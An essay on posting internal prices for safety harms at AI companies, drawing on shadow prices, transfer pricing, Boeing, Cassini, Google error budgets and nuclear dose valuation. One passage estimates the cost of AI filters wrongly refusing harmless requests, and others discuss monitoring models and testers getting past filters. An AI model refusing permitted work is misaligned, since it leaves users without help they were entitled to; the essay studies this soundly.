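# Explicit Prices for Safety Trade-offs Inside AI Companies

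## How a posted price for safety would work

A posted price for safety is a figure that a company's leadership publishes internally for one unit of some harm, such as an hour of outage or a leaked customer record. Staff can then weigh the harm against money, computing power and time without asking permission. The idea is based on the shadow price in economics, which is the value an organisation gives up when a limit on it tightens by one unit. Posted prices might suit many decisions at AI developers, because most safeguards on an AI system slow it down, block some legitimate requests, or occupy chips that could have served customers.

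Suppose a company sells several AI assistants to businesses. About twice a week, one of them deletes data that a customer wanted to keep. The team behind the coding assistant is deciding whether to add a second AI model that reads every command before it runs. This would prevent some of the losses, but it would also add two seconds to each command, and some customers would leave for a faster rival.

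The team could escalate the question to managers, a committee or the board. These senior people see the whole company and have the authority to accept a loss on its behalf, but they know less about the product than the team does, and a company that changes its software every day cannot put each change before a committee. Giving a safety group the right to veto a release is quicker and protects the group from commercial pressure. However, the group bears none of the cost of blocking a release, so it has little reason to ask whether a safeguard is worth its price.

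Thresholds and allowances replace the case-by-case judgement with a rule. Under a threshold, a set response becomes mandatory at some level of capability or risk. For example, every assistant that can delete data might need the second model. Anyone can check whether the team complied, but the rule takes no account of cost above the threshold or of safety below it. An allowance permits a team a fixed amount of harm, perhaps five deletions a quarter, before a stricter rule applies, such as a freeze on new features. The team chooses how to stay within its allowance. But a deletion has no consequence for the team until the allowance runs short, and one team may struggle to meet its allowance while another has plenty left over.

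With a posted price, leadership announces that each deletion counts as a $50,000 loss, and the team includes that loss in its calculations. A company can use all five methods at once for different kinds of decisions. The posted price is the least familiar and needs the most explanation, starting with where a figure like $50,000 would come from.

### Deriving the price

Suppose that leadership has decided how many deletions a year it will accept, and wants the most value from its products within that limit. Write *x* for a complete plan of products and safeguards, V(*x*) for the plan's yearly value in dollars before counting any harm, H(*x*) for the number of deletions it leads to, and *h* for the limit. The problem is to

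maximise V(*x*) subject to H(*x*) ≤ *h*.

The standard method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, turns the limit into a charge of λ dollars per deletion:

L(*x*, λ) = V(*x*) − λ(H(*x*) − *h*).

If λ is too low, the plan that maximises L breaks the limit. If λ is too high, the plan gives up value to prevent more deletions than leadership asked for. In well-behaved problems there is a λ in between at which the best plan under the charge is also the best plan within the limit. Call the value of that plan V\*(*h*). Then

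dV\*/d*h* = λ.

*Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a chapter of university lecture notes, proves this in a few steps. At the best plan the bracket H(*x*) − *h* is zero, so V\*(*h*) equals L. A small change in *h* shifts the best plan slightly, but that plan already maximises L, so the shift has no first-order effect. The multiplier λ shifts too, but it multiplies a bracket that is zero. Only the direct effect of *h* remains, and its coefficient is λ. So λ is what the company gains by accepting one more deletion a year, or loses by accepting one fewer. If the company would have stayed under the limit anyway, λ is zero.

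A safeguard that costs *c* dollars and averts *a* deletions lowers V by *c* and H by *a*, so it changes L by λ*a* − *c*. The team should adopt the safeguard if the price times the harm averted exceeds the cost.

Suppose the company expects 100 deletions a year without safeguards, and its staff know of four ways to prevent some of them.

| Safeguard | Deletions prevented per year | Cost per year | Cost per deletion prevented |
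|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic backups in the data-analysis tool | 20 | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Confirmation prompt in the coding assistant | 10 | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Trial runs on a copy of the data in the office assistant | up to 10 | up to $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Second model in the coding assistant, in place of the prompt | 2 more | $700,000 more | $350,000 |

If leadership will accept 65 deletions, the company has to prevent 35. The cheapest way is to buy all of the backups, all of the prompts and half of the trial runs, for $750,000. Lowering the limit to 64 would take slightly more trial runs and cost another $50,000, so the shadow price is $50,000. It would be $30,000 at a limit of 75, and would jump to $350,000 below 60 because the company would already have bought all the cheaper measures.

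A stricter limit usually means a higher price, and the same is true when the scarce resource is computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its chips among customers, safety research and research into stronger models. Customers lose more with each further unit that safety research takes from them, because each unit is worth more to them when they have fewer left.

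Safeguards often can't be adopted in part. If the office assistant must have trial runs on every command or none, a price just under $50,000 leaves 70 deletions and a price just over it leaves 60, but no price leaves exactly 65. Hugh Everett showed in a 1963 paper, *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, that any solution multipliers lead to is a true one even when choices are all-or-nothing, but that they don't always lead to a solution. Here the company would get the best plan for a limit of 60 deletions or the best plan for a limit of 70, and leadership would have to choose between them.

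Researchers already use this arithmetic to steer the answers of AI models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how unsafe it is, then maximises the helpfulness score while keeping the unsafety score within a limit. The method reduces this to finding a single number, λ, from a small calibration set. λ is an exchange rate between the two scores, whereas a company that posts a price for its staff has to decide what a point of safety is worth in dollars.

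### Two safeguards at $50,000 per incident

In the coding team example, the price is $50,000 and the team can adopt only one of two safeguards. Safeguard A, the confirmation prompt, costs $300,000 a year and prevents 10 incidents. Safeguard B, the second model, costs $1 million and prevents 12.

At the posted price of $50,000 per incident, the 10 incidents A prevents are worth $500,000. A costs $300,000, so it passes with $200,000 to spare. B prevents harm worth $600,000 but costs $1 million, so it fails. Comparing B with A is more useful. B prevents two more incidents for an extra $700,000, or $350,000 each, which is seven times the posted price.

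The step from A to B matters because B's average cost, about $83,000 per incident prevented, can mislead. If leadership had posted a price of $100,000, B would have passed when judged alone, averting $1.2 million of harm for $1 million. A would still have been the better choice, because preventing the last two incidents would still cost $350,000 each. Staff who use a posted price therefore have to list the cheaper alternatives and test each step up from them. A team that offers its manager only B or nothing can win approval for the worse safeguard or, at the lower price, end up with none.

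The example also shows that the price can be rough, because A is the right choice at any figure between $30,000 and $350,000. If $50,000 is correct, leadership could post a figure five times as high and the team would still choose A, but at $25,000 the team would wrongly reject it. The choice also depends on the estimate of harm averted. At $50,000, A is not worthwhile if it prevents six incidents or fewer.

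The team also needs to estimate costs carefully, especially when a safeguard uses chips. If the second model's chips would otherwise have served paying customers, its full cost is more than the electricity and rental bill. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use, and stating that demand has historically exceeded what it has. For such a company, the cost of running a safeguard is whatever it would have earned from the chips' next best use. This is also a shadow price, but for computing power instead of harm, and the coding team needs both figures for its calculation.

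### What a company gains from one price

Without a common figure, each team sets its own. Suppose one team turns down any safeguard that costs more than $10,000 per incident prevented, while another, perhaps after an embarrassing episode, spends $1 million to prevent one incident a year. Both may think they are being sensible. But the first team has been turning down safeguards that cost $20,000 per incident, so if leadership cancels the million-dollar safeguard and gives that team the money, it can prevent 50 incidents. The company then has 49 fewer incidents for the same total spending. A posted price of $50,000 per incident prevented has the same effect without anyone comparing the two teams, because the first team would start buying the $20,000 safeguards and the second would stop funding the million-dollar one.

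Such figures can differ widely, as they do in US public health and safety spending. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published cost estimates for 587 measures. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against injuries, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. In a 1997 report for NCPA, an American think tank, Tammy Tengs found that the 185 measures with national data cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective of them would have saved 1,230,000 years.

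That doubling is probably an overestimate. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) found that the Environmental Protection Agency had put into effect only eleven of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. Tengs had told the Senate that the study assumed no implementation for just 20 of the 185. So the study must have assumed that somebody was paying for at least 59 measures that no agency required, and reallocated money that nobody was spending. Tengs answered that firms might have adopted some of the measures anyway. Heinzerling doubts that they would have adopted such expensive controls, and the objection seems right. The study also left out every benefit that its sources had not expressed as lives saved, which counts heavily against environmental rules.

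The first of these faults is easier to avoid inside one company, because both teams' money comes from the same accounts and leadership can check that it is available to move, but the second is no easier to avoid. If one team's safeguard prevents incidents that appear in a log and another's prevents harm that nobody records, a common price will move money from the second team to the first, even if that makes no one safer.

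### Why leave the decision to the team

The case for letting staff decide goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In textbook theory, two goods should trade off at the same rate in all their uses, which is the lesson of the two teams above. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted this and asked how it could be achieved when no single person has the necessary knowledge. Much of that knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle or whose skills the firm is wasting. By its nature it "cannot enter into statistics", so a central board never receives it. The "man on the spot" therefore has to decide, but he lacks the view of the whole. A price gives him the information he needs from beyond his own situation. When tin becomes scarce, most of its users never learn why, but they need to know only that it costs more.

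The coding team may know that most deletions come from one kind of command, or that customers click through confirmation prompts without reading them. A committee would learn this late or not at all. The team doesn't know how bad the company considers a deletion compared with a slower product, but leadership can express that as a single price. If leadership raises the price of a deletion from $50,000 to $80,000, the team can respond without reading a report on the other assistants.

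Hayek was writing about market prices, which result from many people buying and selling. Nobody trades in deletions inside the company, and the customers who lose data cannot bid. But Hayek also considered a single planner. He argued that even one mind that knew everything about a small economy would need "rates of equivalence", numbers that sum up how much each scarce thing matters, because it could not rethink the whole plan at every small change. A posted price is such a number, so Hayek's essay supports using a price once there is one, but gives leadership much less help in finding it.

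Jack Hirshleifer examined the question inside the firm in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956). A transfer price is what one division of a company charges another. *The Static Theory of Transfer Pricing* (Enzer, 1975) sets out the model with one division that manufactures a product and another that finishes and sells it. The firm earns the most at the quantity where the market price equals the sum of the two divisions' marginal costs (the cost of one more unit). If headquarters sets the transfer price at the manufacturing division's marginal cost at that quantity, the manufacturing division will want to make exactly that much and the selling division will want to buy exactly that much, even though each considers only its own profit.

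Enzer's main objection is that the selling division can raise its own profit at the firm's expense by buying slightly less, because manufacturing's marginal cost then falls and the transfer price falls with it. Headquarters has to forbid this, which amounts to telling the division how much to buy and leaves it little independence. A posted price for harm avoids this problem as long as the figure stays fixed while teams decide. If leadership recalculates it every year from the costs teams report, the problem returns, because a team that dislikes safeguards has a reason to report whatever will lower next year's price.

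### What a price needs

A posted price first needs a unit. A deletion is a fairly good one, but losing a draft and losing a customer database should not count the same. Leadership can post separate prices by severity. Each new category makes the list more accurate but harder to use, and any category still groups cases that differ in ways the team handling them can see.

Somebody then has to measure how many units a safeguard prevents, which is harder than counting how many occur. The coding team could turn the confirmation prompt on for half of its customers and compare the two groups. This works for an event that happens twice a week, but if an event has never happened, the team has no counts to compare and the result looks precise while depending entirely on a guess. If nobody estimates a harm, the calculation treats it as zero, however high the price.

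A posted price also depends on honest estimates, and research on transfer pricing suggests that honesty can't be assumed. Baldenius (2008), in *Internal Pricing*, considers Hirshleifer's result important in theory but of limited practical value, because headquarters usually does not know the marginal costs. It relies on figures that the supplying division sets or influences, and the division inflates them. In the example, a product team that wants to ship can block the confirmation prompt by estimating its cost at $510,000 instead of $300,000, or by predicting that it will prevent five incidents instead of ten. A safety team that wants funding can understate the cost or overstate the number of incidents prevented. A company can have someone else make the estimate, or compare forecasts with outcomes and let the record affect people's pay. Baldenius finds that adding non-financial measures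 to managers' contracts reduces the distortion in trade between divisions, which suggests that paying teams on profit alone would work poorly with a posted price.

The last requirement is a person or body with the right to set the figure. The $50,000 price above was derived from a limit of 65 deletions, but nothing in the derivation justifies that limit. If a deletion costs the customer $200,000 and the company only a $20,000 refund, a price based on the company's accounts is a tenth of the customer's loss, and even teams that follow it faithfully will spend too little on safety. The accounts omit external harm, which falls on people outside the company. Leadership can correct for this by posting a higher price than the company's own losses justify, but it is then making a moral judgement about other people's losses. Heinzerling objects to the life-saving studies partly because they rest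 on disputed judgements about whose lives are worth saving, which a formula does not settle.

No AI developer appears to have published a price list of this kind, though one could exist as an internal document. The research literature mostly does not set a price either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of limits on AI risk, reports the value of services and the level of risk separately, without converting one into the other. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who choose safeguards by the safety gained per unit of usefulness lost, but it gives no dollar figure. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on approval rules for their largest safety decisions.

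## Boeing, Cassini and Google: prices and allowances in engineering

Engineering organisations outside AI have for decades let staff settle trade-offs like these. Boeing put a price on weight, the Cassini mission to Saturn let its instrument teams trade fixed shares of scarce resources, and Google gives its online services an allowance for failures.

### Boeing's price for a pound

Every pound on an airliner adds to the fuel it burns on every flight, but lighter parts usually cost more to make. Donald Reinertsen, an American consultant on product development, describes how Boeing handled this trade-off when it designed the 777 in the early 1990s. Any designer could, without anyone's approval, add up to $300 to the cost of the aircraft to save a pound of weight. If a new bracket weighed two pounds less and cost $500 more, the designer could adopt it, because each pound saved cost only $250.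 If it cost $700 more, or $350 per pound, the designer would keep the heavier bracket.

*Airplanes to Application Development* (Kern, 2010) explains why Boeing might have wanted such a rule. The 777 had 240 design teams of up to 40 people, and each started with its own weight and cost goals. The goals were imprecise, because every system on an aircraft affects the others, so somebody had to adjust them as the design progressed. With a price on weight, the teams could make these adjustments themselves. A team that found a cheap way to save more weight than its goal required had a reason to use it.

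The evidence for the $300 figure is weak. Kern also gives $300 and adds that the rule let 5,000 engineers make decisions, but cites no source and may be repeating Reinertsen. The headcount is about right, since Design News (1996) reported that Boeing had 4,200 engineers on the 777 at the peak. Another 20,000 engineers worked for suppliers, and neither Reinertsen's story nor Kern's slides makes clear whether those engineers could use the rule.

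A few hundred dollars is at least the right order of magnitude. The National Research Council's *Materials Research to Meet 21st-Century Defense Needs* (2003) estimated that removing one pound from a commercial aircraft saves $200 in fuel over the aircraft's life. In lecture transcripts collected under the title *Boeing aircraft disc weight savings analysis (1990 LGO study)*, an MIT lecturer recalls that students obtained Boeing's confidential figure, $188, around 1990. But in *Boeing aircraft door manufacturing and cost analysis*, from another lecture, the $188 comes from a student's analysis. The lecturer and the Council also use the same round numbers for cars and military aircraft, so their figures may not be independent.

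The best evidence that Boeing priced weight comes from a former employee. Greg Rucks worked for four years on the 787, a later airliner, and wrote *What Automakers Can Learn From Boeing’s Culture of Weight Reduction* for RMI, an American energy nonprofit. Rucks says that Boeing calculates what saving a pound is worth in fuel and maintenance over an aircraft's life, but doesn't give the figure. In this account, it appears in studies that go to senior leaders, so decisions are still escalated and designers have less freedom than in Reinertsen's story. Boeing therefore almost certainly had a price for weight, and $300 is plausible, but the claim that any designer could spend it without asking rests mostly on Reinertsen.

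In the trade magazine *Machine Design*, Reinertsen set out a general method for finding such prices. A company first projects a product's profit over its whole life. It then calculates how much profit it would lose from each setback on its own, such as a six-month delay or a 10% rise in unit cost. Dividing the loss by the size of the setback gives a price. One company printed its prices on wallet cards. In one of Reinertsen's examples, a month's delay costs $500,000 and an extra 1% of revenue is worth $100,000. At those prices, a feature that raised revenue by 5% but delayed the launch by three months would add $500,000 but lose $1.5 million.

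Even a rough price is a large improvement on intuition. Reinertsen suggests asking each member of a project team separately what it would be worth to finish three months early. The highest answer is typically about 50 times the lowest, and in 15 years no team relying on intuition had a spread of less than ten to one. The difference between $188 and $300 for Boeing's figure is small by comparison.

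Using one price for the whole aircraft can be a bigger problem. According to the National Research Council, a pound saved on a turbine disc inside an engine can be worth ten times as much as a pound saved on the fuselage, because a lighter engine needs less wing structure to carry it. A designer who used $300 a pound for both would turn down engine changes that were well worth their cost.

Reinertsen also assigns no value to a technical improvement unless customers will pay for it. Airlines will pay for a lighter aircraft because they buy the fuel. Rucks contrasts them with car buyers, who historically cared little about running costs. A carmaker that followed Reinertsen's method would have put a low price on weight, even though its customers were paying for the extra fuel. The method would also put a low price on a safety harm that customers don't notice.

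### Trading resources on Cassini

Boeing had to calculate its price, but Cassini's managers let the instrument teams set prices by trading with one another. Cassini was a NASA and European Space Agency mission with 18 scientific instruments, each built by a separate team under a lead scientist. Each instrument needed money and a share of the spacecraft's mass, electrical power and data capacity. In *Space Policy* in 1997, R. R. Wessen and D. Porter described the exchange that allocated these resources. *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* (Matson, 2011), a later account by the mission's project scientist, describes its rules.

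On a traditional mission, a payload manager keeps a reserve of each resource and hands it out to instruments that get into trouble. Matson lists several problems with this. Teams hide whatever they have to spare in case the manager takes it. Teams that report trouble early get help, while a team that struggles on may later find nothing left. If the reserve runs low, the manager may have to cancel an instrument. The manager also knows less about the instruments than the teams do. For about half a dozen of Cassini's instruments, all the world's experts belonged to the teams, so no outsider could judge their requests.

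At the start, Cassini's managers negotiated a contract for each instrument and had experts check that the team could deliver it. They then divided the whole payload reserve, about 15%, among the lead scientists as kilograms, watts, kilobits per second and dollars for each financial year. The teams could trade these resources, and any instrument that arrived on time and within its holdings would fly. Teams reported all offers and trades electronically, nobody had to accept an offer, and a completed trade was final. The project manager, the project scientist and the payload manager could veto trades.

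Many useful trades needed more than two parties. NASA (2013) gives the example of a team that passes mass to a second team, which pays dollars to a third, which supplies power to the first. Cassini had a broker and software to find such chains. Teams could also lend money they did not need that year at interest. Spare mass and power would be worthless once the spacecraft launched, so teams had good reason to offer them before then.

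The exchange also gave teams a reason not to exaggerate their needs. A team that needs three kilograms loses nothing by asking a payload manager for five, but on Cassini it had to give up something for the extra two. NASA's *Automated Pollution Control* describes the exchange as a way to get teams to reveal their requirements. This partly addresses the problem of inflated estimates that Baldenius found in transfer pricing.

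Eight earlier NASA missions, developed in the 1980s, cost on average 121% more than their allocation, and their mass was 24% over, according to *Optimization of Space System Development Resources*. *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance* reports that the instruments in a newer sample of 26 missions cost on average 74% more than planned. Both works call Cassini's results "spectacular", though one puts the number of instruments in the exchange at 11 and the other at 12. Matson counts 18 and uses a simpler measure of success, that all of them flew to Saturn.

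*Optimization of space system development resources* describes a computer model of teams that barter in this way. The model's builder checked it against Cassini's conditions at the start and end of development, then ran it 300 times. On average, the simulated instruments finished 3.4% under their cost allocation. This makes it more plausible that barter can hold costs down, but a model fitted to one successful mission can't show that barter caused the success. Cassini's teams also had expert reviews before they began, a guaranteed place on the spacecraft if they kept to their contracts, and no central reserve to fall back on. Any of these could have restrained spending without barter.

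The method has not spread widely either. According to both works on overruns, space projects have tried it only twice, on Cassini and on Terra, an Earth-observing satellite. *Market-Based Systems for Solving Space Exploration Resource Allocation Problems* reports that an earlier, similar market for NASA's Deep Space Network of antennas never got beyond the experimental phase.

The Cassini teams traded resources, not rights to harm someone. But NASA reports that their exchange became the pattern for a Southern California market in pollution credits, which give permission to emit. Teams at an AI company could trade chips for engineers' time, much as Cassini's traded kilograms for watts. They could also trade allowances for a harm, but only if someone could measure each team's harm as reliably as NASA could weigh an instrument.

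### Google's allowance of failure

Google employs site reliability engineers to keep its services running. They often disagree with the developers who build new features, because Google judges developers largely on how fast they release software and reliability engineers on how rarely it fails. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes how an "error budget" settles these disagreements.

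Product managers at Google set a target for each service, such as 99.9% availability. The remaining 0.1% is the service's allowance. Over thirty days, or 43,200 minutes, the service may be down for 43.2 minutes, which matches the availability table in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016). A target of 99.99% would leave 4.3 minutes. Google's services rarely fail everywhere at once, so Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes. With a 99.9% target, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

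A monitoring system measures how much of the allowance has been used, so neither side can argue about it. While any allowance remains, developers can release what they like. Once they have used it up, releases stop and the team works on reliability. Developers who see the allowance running low therefore have a reason to test more carefully, to avoid losing the next launch. Google notes that this depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch.

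The freeze has exceptions. Google's model policy, *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), allows urgent repairs and security fixes, and sends disputes about the calculation or the response to the chief technology officer. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) describes a "silver bullet", which lets product managers override a freeze to release a critical feature. They can do this only rarely, and the company must investigate each use as a failure. A team that keeps running out of allowance can also loosen its target. That is reasonable if users don't mind a few more errors, but it lets the people who want to launch change the limit that stops them.

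Even without an override, an exhausted allowance may not stop releases. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) works through an hour in which half of all requests fail, which is equivalent to 30 minutes of complete outage and uses about 70% of the 30-day allowance for a 99.9% availability target. Ordinary background errors use another 50%, so the service is over its limit. Releases still continue if engineers have found the cause and think it unlikely to recur. If nobody can find the cause, releases stop, and once the service has used up a 90-day allowance, the engineers go to senior executives. The policy deliberately favours speed, and Tipton and Bramley say that a team with a high availability target would probably write a different one.

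A freeze is a sensible penalty for Google because, according to Thurgood, software changes cause roughly 70% of its outages. But Hilton and colleagues have seen developers keep building during a freeze and then release everything at once, which causes a week of unusually frequent failures. The penalty can also vary with the date. If the allowance resets on the first of each month, a team that exceeds it on day 1 can't release for the rest of the month, while a team that exceeds it on day 28 may lose nothing. Hilton and colleagues recommend measuring over the last 30 days instead.

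The scheme also uses a price, but to choose the reliability target. To decide whether a service should move from 99.9% to 99.99% availability, Google multiplies the improvement of 0.09 percentage points by the service's revenue. For a service that earns $1 million, the improvement is worth $900, and Google should make it only if it costs less. If the $1 million is a month's revenue, this values a minute of complete outage at about $23. Once the target is set, Google manages releases with the allowance, so developers don't have to estimate how many minutes of failure each release might cause.

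The $900 covers only Google's lost revenue. When a service such as Gmail fails, the businesses that rely on it lose working time. For its paid office services, Google sets an external target and a stricter internal one. Its contracts impose penalties if it misses the external target, so Google bears part of its customers' losses.

Google considers some failures serious enough to act on regardless of how much of the allowance is left. In its example of an app that stores contacts, a profile picture that sometimes fails to load is an ordinary error. But if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to shut down the whole service while engineers investigate, accepting more downtime to stop the leak.

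Google also tries not to exceed a reliability target by much, because extra reliability takes engineers away from new features. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* says more bluntly that a team may spend its allowance on anything it wants. This is sensible for brief outages, which most users can't tell apart from a bad phone connection. It would be a bad approach to injuries or thefts, where any unused allowance means fewer people were harmed.

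### Why engineers could decide for themselves

Staff at all three organisations could measure the relevant quantity quickly. Google checks its services every week or even every day. A Boeing designer could calculate a part's weight from the drawing, and although the fuel savings would take decades to arrive, weight predicts them well. An organisation that can measure quickly can stop requiring approval in advance, because it can check afterwards whether a team's forecasts were accurate.

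Most of the loss also fell on the organisation that made the decision. A Cassini team that used too much mass risked its own place on the spacecraft. Google lost advertising revenue when its advertising systems failed. Boeing's case is less direct because airlines pay for the fuel, but they compare running costs before they buy aircraft. Leaders could therefore base the price or allowance on their organisation's interests and still account for most of the people affected.

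Mistakes were also fairly easy to undo, at least for a while. Google can withdraw a bad release. Boeing could redesign a heavy bracket before production, and a Cassini team that had given up too much power could try to trade for more before launch. This matters because the first price is likely to be wrong. If $300 a pound had made the aircraft too expensive, Boeing could have lowered the figure and revised some of the parts.

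### Which AI quantities are similar

An AI developer can apply the same tests to its own trade-offs.

| Quantity | Visible within weeks? | Who bears the loss? | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | Yes, by reviewing a sample | Users, and the company when they leave | Yes, for future requests |
| Response delay | Yes, immediately | Users, and the company when they leave | Yes |
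| Computing power used by a safeguard | Yes, immediately | The company | Yes |
| Deleted customer data | Usually | Mostly the customer, unless a contract shifts it | Only with a backup |
| Leaked private conversations | Sometimes | The users | No |
| Help with a serious crime | Rarely | Strangers | No |
| Theft of the model itself | Perhaps | The company and possibly strangers | No, because the thief can copy it |

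A wrongful refusal happens when a model or a filter turns down a harmless request. Suppose a service refuses 50,000 requests in a month, and reviewers read a random 1,000 of them and judge 200 to be harmless. The company can then estimate about 10,000 wrongful refusals, give or take 1,250. At a posted price of $5 each, they cost $50,000 a month, which a team can compare with the cost of a more precise filter. The estimate is imperfect because reviewers will disagree about borderline requests and some users give up before they ask. But the company can repeat it every month and adjust the filter if the number is too high.

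Delay is easier to measure, but it needs more than one price. Google requires that the advertisements beside its search results never slow the search down, but it lets advertisements on other companies' websites load hundreds of milliseconds later and saves money by serving them from fewer places. An AI developer that uses a second model to check answers for danger could likewise price the added delay differently for each product. Half a second might ruin a spoken conversation but make no difference to a coding assistant that works overnight, so a company-wide price would be too low for the first or too high for the second.

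The computing power that a safeguard uses is the closest match to Boeing's pounds and Cassini's watts, because the company already meters its chips and pays for them. Google offers its teams fast data storage and a slower version that can cost as little as 10% to 50% of the price, and lets each team choose. A central safety group could similarly offer a fast version of its monitoring model and a cheaper, slower one, and let product teams choose. Teams that didn't need an immediate answer would then have a reason to take the slower version.

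All three of these quantities measure what a company gives up for safety, but it also needs to know what harm a safeguard prevents. It can find this out for some harms, such as deleted data, because deletions leave a record and customers complain about them. A developer that keeps backups and compensates customers could therefore treat deletions much as Google treats failed requests. Leaked conversations are closer to Google's leaked contacts, and it would be hard to defend an allowance that lets a team keep launching until it has leaked a certain number of them.

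If a model gives a user dangerous advice, the developer may have a copy of the answer but will seldom learn what the user did with it. The developer can measure a proxy instead, such as how often hired testers get past a filter, but this is a much weaker proxy than weight was for Boeing. Physics determines how weight affects fuel use, while how well a test predicts real attacks depends on what attackers try next, and they can change their methods once they learn how the filter works.

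Some disasters are also too rare to track by counting them. A Google service that handles a million requests with a 99.9% target will have failed hundreds of times before it reaches its limit. But if a company wants to keep the chance of some disaster below 1% a year, it has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one if the true risk is 1% a year, and a 60% chance even if the true risk is 5%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the company was within its limit, and if the disaster did happen, a freeze on new releases would come too late to prevent it.

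A freeze may also fail to stop a harm already under way. Most of Google's outages come from changes, so a freeze there reduces outages, but an AI model already in use can go on giving dangerous answers while its developer releases nothing new. The developer would have to restrict or withdraw the model, and the lost revenue would make that penalty much harder to enforce than a delayed feature.

An AI developer could easily post prices for the costs of safeguards and leave the benefits for later, because the costs are easier to measure. Its staff could then put a figure on the reasons to remove a safeguard but not on the reasons to keep it. Until it can estimate the benefits, the developer would do better to set the required level of protection first and let teams use prices only to find the cheapest way of reaching it. Similarly, Boeing's designers could pay to make a bracket lighter, but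 it still had to be strong enough for the aircraft to pass certification.

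## Nuclear plants: a money value for radiation dose

Boeing, the Cassini mission and Google priced or rationed losses that fell largely on themselves. Nuclear regulators and operators went further and put a price on a small chance of killing someone. When operators consider adding shielding, installing a new filter or replacing a worker with a robot, they can multiply the radiation dose the change would avoid by a money value per unit of dose, then compare the result with the cost of the change.

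### Dose and the duty to reduce it

The rem is a unit of the radiation a person receives, weighted for how much harm it is likely to do. A chest X-ray typically gives 10 millirem, or a hundredth of a rem, according to Fortune (2026). Most countries outside the United States use the sievert, which equals 100 rem. The collective dose is the sum of the doses of everyone in a group, measured in person-rem or man-sieverts. Ten workers who receive one rem each have a collective dose of 10 person-rem, and so do 1,000 people who each have one chest X-ray.

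American rules limit a worker to 5 rem a year and a member of the public to 0.1 rem. Operators must also keep doses below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable", a rule called ALARA (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The official definition lets them consider the state of technology and the cost of an improvement relative to its benefit. A plant could always add more shielding, so operators need some idea of how much cost is reasonable. In 1973 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body, suggested assigning a sum of money to each unit of collective dose.

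### How the NRC builds its figure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) multiplies the chance that a unit of dose causes a fatal cancer by the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people pay for many small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. The NRC sets out the calculation in *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022):

$9.0 million per death × 0.00058 deaths per person-rem ≈ $5,200 per person-rem.

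Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from wages. Suppose workers in a dangerous job earn $900 a year more than similar workers in a safe one, and face an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying each year. Ten thousand of them together receive an extra $9 million for one expected death, so the estimated value of a statistical life is $9 million. This figure measures how people trade money against small risks, not what any of them would accept in exchange for certain death. US government guidance warns analysts not to apply it to an identifiable person or to a large risk.

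Wages are imperfect evidence of how people value safety. Accident records are incomplete, and workers who stay calm in danger may earn more because they are good at the job, not because it is risky. Researchers can instead ask people what they would pay for safety, but respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly and find it hard to imagine a very small change in risk. The NRC averaged existing figures from the Department of Transportation ($9.3 million) and the Environmental Protection Agency ($8.7 million) instead of doing new research. The Environmental Protection Agency's figure relied on 26 studies, 21 of them about wages.

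The cancer figure also comes from the Environmental Protection Agency, which estimates 5.8 deaths for every 10,000 person-rem, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.8 to 10. To allow for uncertainty, the NRC tells analysts to repeat their calculations at $2,600 and $7,800. That range looks too narrow, because at the top of the cancer interval the price would be $9,000, even if $9 million were exactly the right value for a statistical life.

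### From $1,000 to $5,200

| Year | Price per person-rem | Value of a statistical life | Harm per 10,000 person-rem | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | Not used | Not used | Health; from 1985, all losses outside the plant |
| 1995 | $2,000 | $3 million | 7.3, including some nonfatal harm | Health |
| 2022 | $5,200, in 2014 dollars | $9.0 million | 5.8 deaths | Fatal cancers |

The NRC adopted its first figure, $1,000, as an interim measure. Published studies gave values from $10 to $980, and the Commission stated that it had no adequate basis for choosing among them. In 2022, only designers of systems that treat a reactor's radioactive waste still had to use the interim figure, because the NRC had not changed the regulation for those systems since 1975.

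In 1985 NRC staff redefined the $1,000 to cover all losses outside the plant, including property damage. The NRC (1995) then doubled the figure and restricted it to health effects, so the price of health effects alone more than doubled.

The price later rose to $5,200 entirely because the value of a statistical life tripled. The estimate of harm per person-rem fell by about a fifth, partly because the earlier estimate included nonfatal cancers and hereditary harm while the current one covers only deaths. A price that omits nonfatal cancers is too low, and NRC staff were still writing guidance on them in 2022.

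The NRC also did not adjust the $2,000 figure for inflation, so by 2014 it had lost more than a third of its purchasing power, although nobody had decided to value safety less. The NRC now has a formula that updates the price every year for inflation and growth in real earnings.

### A $40,000 shield

Suppose a plant can buy a $40,000 shield that would spare its maintenance crews 10 person-rem. At the old price of $2,000 per person-rem, avoiding that dose is worth $20,000 and the plant should not buy the shield, but at $5,200 it is worth $52,000 and the plant should.

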